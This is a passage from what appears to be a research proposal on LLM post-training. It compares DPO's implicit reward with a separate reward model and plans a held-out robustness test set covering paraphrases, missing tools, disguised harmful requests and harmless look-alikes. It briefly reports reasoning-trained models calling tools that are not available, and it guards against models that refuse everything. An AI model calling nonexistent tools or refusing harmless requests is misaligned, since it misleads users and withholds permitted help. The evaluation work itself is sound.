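| Maths | familiar maths | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Maths | maths, with answers worded differently | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Maths | chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

DPO's implicit reward does badly when the wording changes but the meaning stays the same. On a new subject, it can do better than a separate reward model, and Razin and colleagues leave the reason open.

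They do explain the trouble with rewording. A separate reward model reads its score off the internal vector $h$ that the language model computes for a whole answer. If those vectors stay fixed, one training step on a pair changes the score of some other answer $\bar y$, to a prompt $\bar x$, in proportion to

$$\big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\; h_{x,y_w}-h_{x,y_l}\big\rangle$$

Answers with similar meanings tend to have similar vectors, so their rewards rise or fall together even if they share no words. DPO's implied reward, by contrast, is calculated from token probabilities, which compete with one another. If the chosen reply to the student with the late assignment begins with "Certainly", making that word more likely can make "Sure" less likely in the same position, an effect closely related to likelihood displacement.

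In a small experiment, Razin and colleagues wrote four replies that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, then trained models to prefer the ones that agreed. Both kinds of reward ranked the original replies perfectly. On paraphrases, the separate reward model still ranked perfectly, but the implied reward was right only about 2% of the time. That is far worse than guessing, so training had led the implied reward to favour paraphrases that disagreed.

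They also rule out the idea that the implied reward ranks badly because the model has to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. They trained a model to recognise routes that visit every point of a network exactly once and return to the start. The model ranked 99.3% of the test pairs correctly but could not produce a single correct route.

These results favour training a separate reward model on preference pairs if the main concern is new wording, but doing so could make robustness to new subjects worse. Ranking accuracy is also only indirect evidence about what a model will write, as Tang and colleagues found. Lin and colleagues tested how the two are connected by using each kind of reward to label fresh answers for two more rounds of DPO. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the separate reward model and to 11.1% with the implied reward. So a reward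 that generalises better can produce a better model, at least in chat.

### Behaviour that the rewards leave out

DPO could help robustness mainly by training behaviour that has no grader, such as responding to requests with missing information or to attempts to get round safety training. Without DPO, a recipe might train this behaviour with SFT alone.

Reinforcement learning on reasoning can also create new failures in areas it doesn't reward. In *The Reasoning Trap* (2025), Yin, Sha and colleagues found that training models to reason better made them more likely to call tools that weren't available, even when the training used only maths problems and no tools. DPO reduced the problem but made the models less useful. In a short DPO experiment on Nemotron 3 Nano, Nvidia reduced it without making the model less useful, at least on the two benchmarks it reported.

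Running DPO before reinforcement learning may not prevent such failures, since the later training can undo its effects. A developer worried about missing tools might do better to penalise false tool calls in the reward, or to run DPO after reinforcement learning.

The scores that Olmo 3's developers published for each stage show how hard it is to generalise. IFBench tests unusual instructions, and the team kept it as an unseen test. These are the scores for the two 32B models:

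| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After RL | After longer RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasoning) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| Instruct (non-reasoning) | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 | – |

DPO lowered the reasoning model's score by 2.6 points and raised the other model's by 6.6. Safety scores also moved in different directions in the two models. The models had different SFT data and preference pairs, so this table doesn't show a single effect of DPO.

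Reinforcement learning had a much larger effect on the reasoning model. It also narrowed the gap between IFBench and the more familiar IFEval, from 46 points after DPO to 26 after the longer run. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can improve performance on new instructions. But its training rewarded the model for following other precise instructions that a program could check, so IFBench tested the same skill on new instructions. Jailbreaks, prompts written to get past safety training, would be a harder test of transfer. Every model in the table also went through DPO before reinforcement learning, so the table doesn't show how any of them would have done without DPO.

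### A test set for the ablation

The planned experiment needs a separate test set for robustness, which the lab doesn't look at while tuning. About 6,500 prompts would cover the main kinds of failure:

| Part | Prompts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| New wording | 500 maths and knowledge questions, each in its original form, paraphrased and translated | accuracy, and the drop from the original wording |
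| New tasks | 1,000 puzzles and instructions of types absent from all training stages, including IFBench | accuracy |
| Missing tools | 500 questions with no tools and 500 with only irrelevant ones | share of answers that call a missing or irrelevant tool |
| Adversarial prompts | 500 disguised harmful requests and 500 harmless ones that look similar | refusals of the first, useful answers to the second |
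| Earlier abilities | 2,000 prompts on other languages, long documents, multi-turn chat and citing sources | change from the base model and from the SFT checkpoint |

Without the harmless requests, a model that refuses everything would look very safe. The lab should remove any prompt that overlaps with the SFT data, preference pairs or reinforcement-learning prompts, and use jailbreak methods that appear in none of them. For open-ended answers, it can use the same outside judge as in the main experiment.

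Testing one model with four answers to each prompt would take about 290 GPU-hours, or roughly $600, at the generation speed of Olmo's reinforcement-learning run. That is cheap enough to test every arm more than once. The lab should test before reinforcement learning, halfway through it and at the end, because a benefit from DPO might appear early and then vanish.

A model that is better at everything will usually score higher on unfamiliar prompts too. To separate robustness from general ability, the lab can calculate

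$$\big[S_{\text{new}}^{\text{DPO+RL}}-S_{\text{new}}^{\text{RL}}\big]-\big[S_{\text{familiar}}^{\text{DPO+RL}}-S_{\text{familiar}}^{\text{RL}}\big]$$

where $S$ is the score on matched sets of new and familiar prompts. Suppose the model with DPO scores 80 on familiar wording and 60 on new wording, and the model without it scores 77 and 60. The result is −3: DPO added three points on familiar wording, but none of that carried over. A developer should still look at the raw scores, since a model with a larger drop can be the better one on both sets.

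These tests need a wider margin than the main ten-benchmark average. If two models disagree on 15% of 1,000 prompts, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 1.2 points, not counting variation between training runs. With a margin of three points, a model trained without DPO would pass only if its measured loss was below about one point. For jailbreaks, a lab might reasonably want a smaller margin and more prompts.

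Each hypothesis predicts a different pattern:

| Hypothesis | Predicted result |
|---|---|
| On-policy SFT data makes models more robust (Lambert) | the copy trained on its own answers has fewer odd failures, with or without DPO |
| DPO repairs damage from outside SFT data | DPO restores earlier abilities in the copy trained on another model's answers, and does little for the other copy |
| Offline training causes forgetting, whatever the loss | DPO and extra SFT both lose earlier abilities and move far from the SFT checkpoint |
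| DPO learns too much about exact wording | the preference-reward arm beats DPO on paraphrases and translations, but not necessarily on new subjects |
| DPO covers behaviour that the rewards miss | RL alone does worse on jailbreaks and missing tools, and adding a preference reward closes the gap |
| Long reinforcement learning erases DPO's effects | the arms differ before reinforcement learning and converge by the end |

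Olmo's preference data may include too few pairs involving jailbreaks or missing tools to test the fifth hypothesis properly. The lab should count these pairs first. If there are hardly any, it could add a few thousand and give the same pairs to the preference-reward arm. If DPO then helps but the benefit fades during reinforcement learning, the lab should next try running DPO last.
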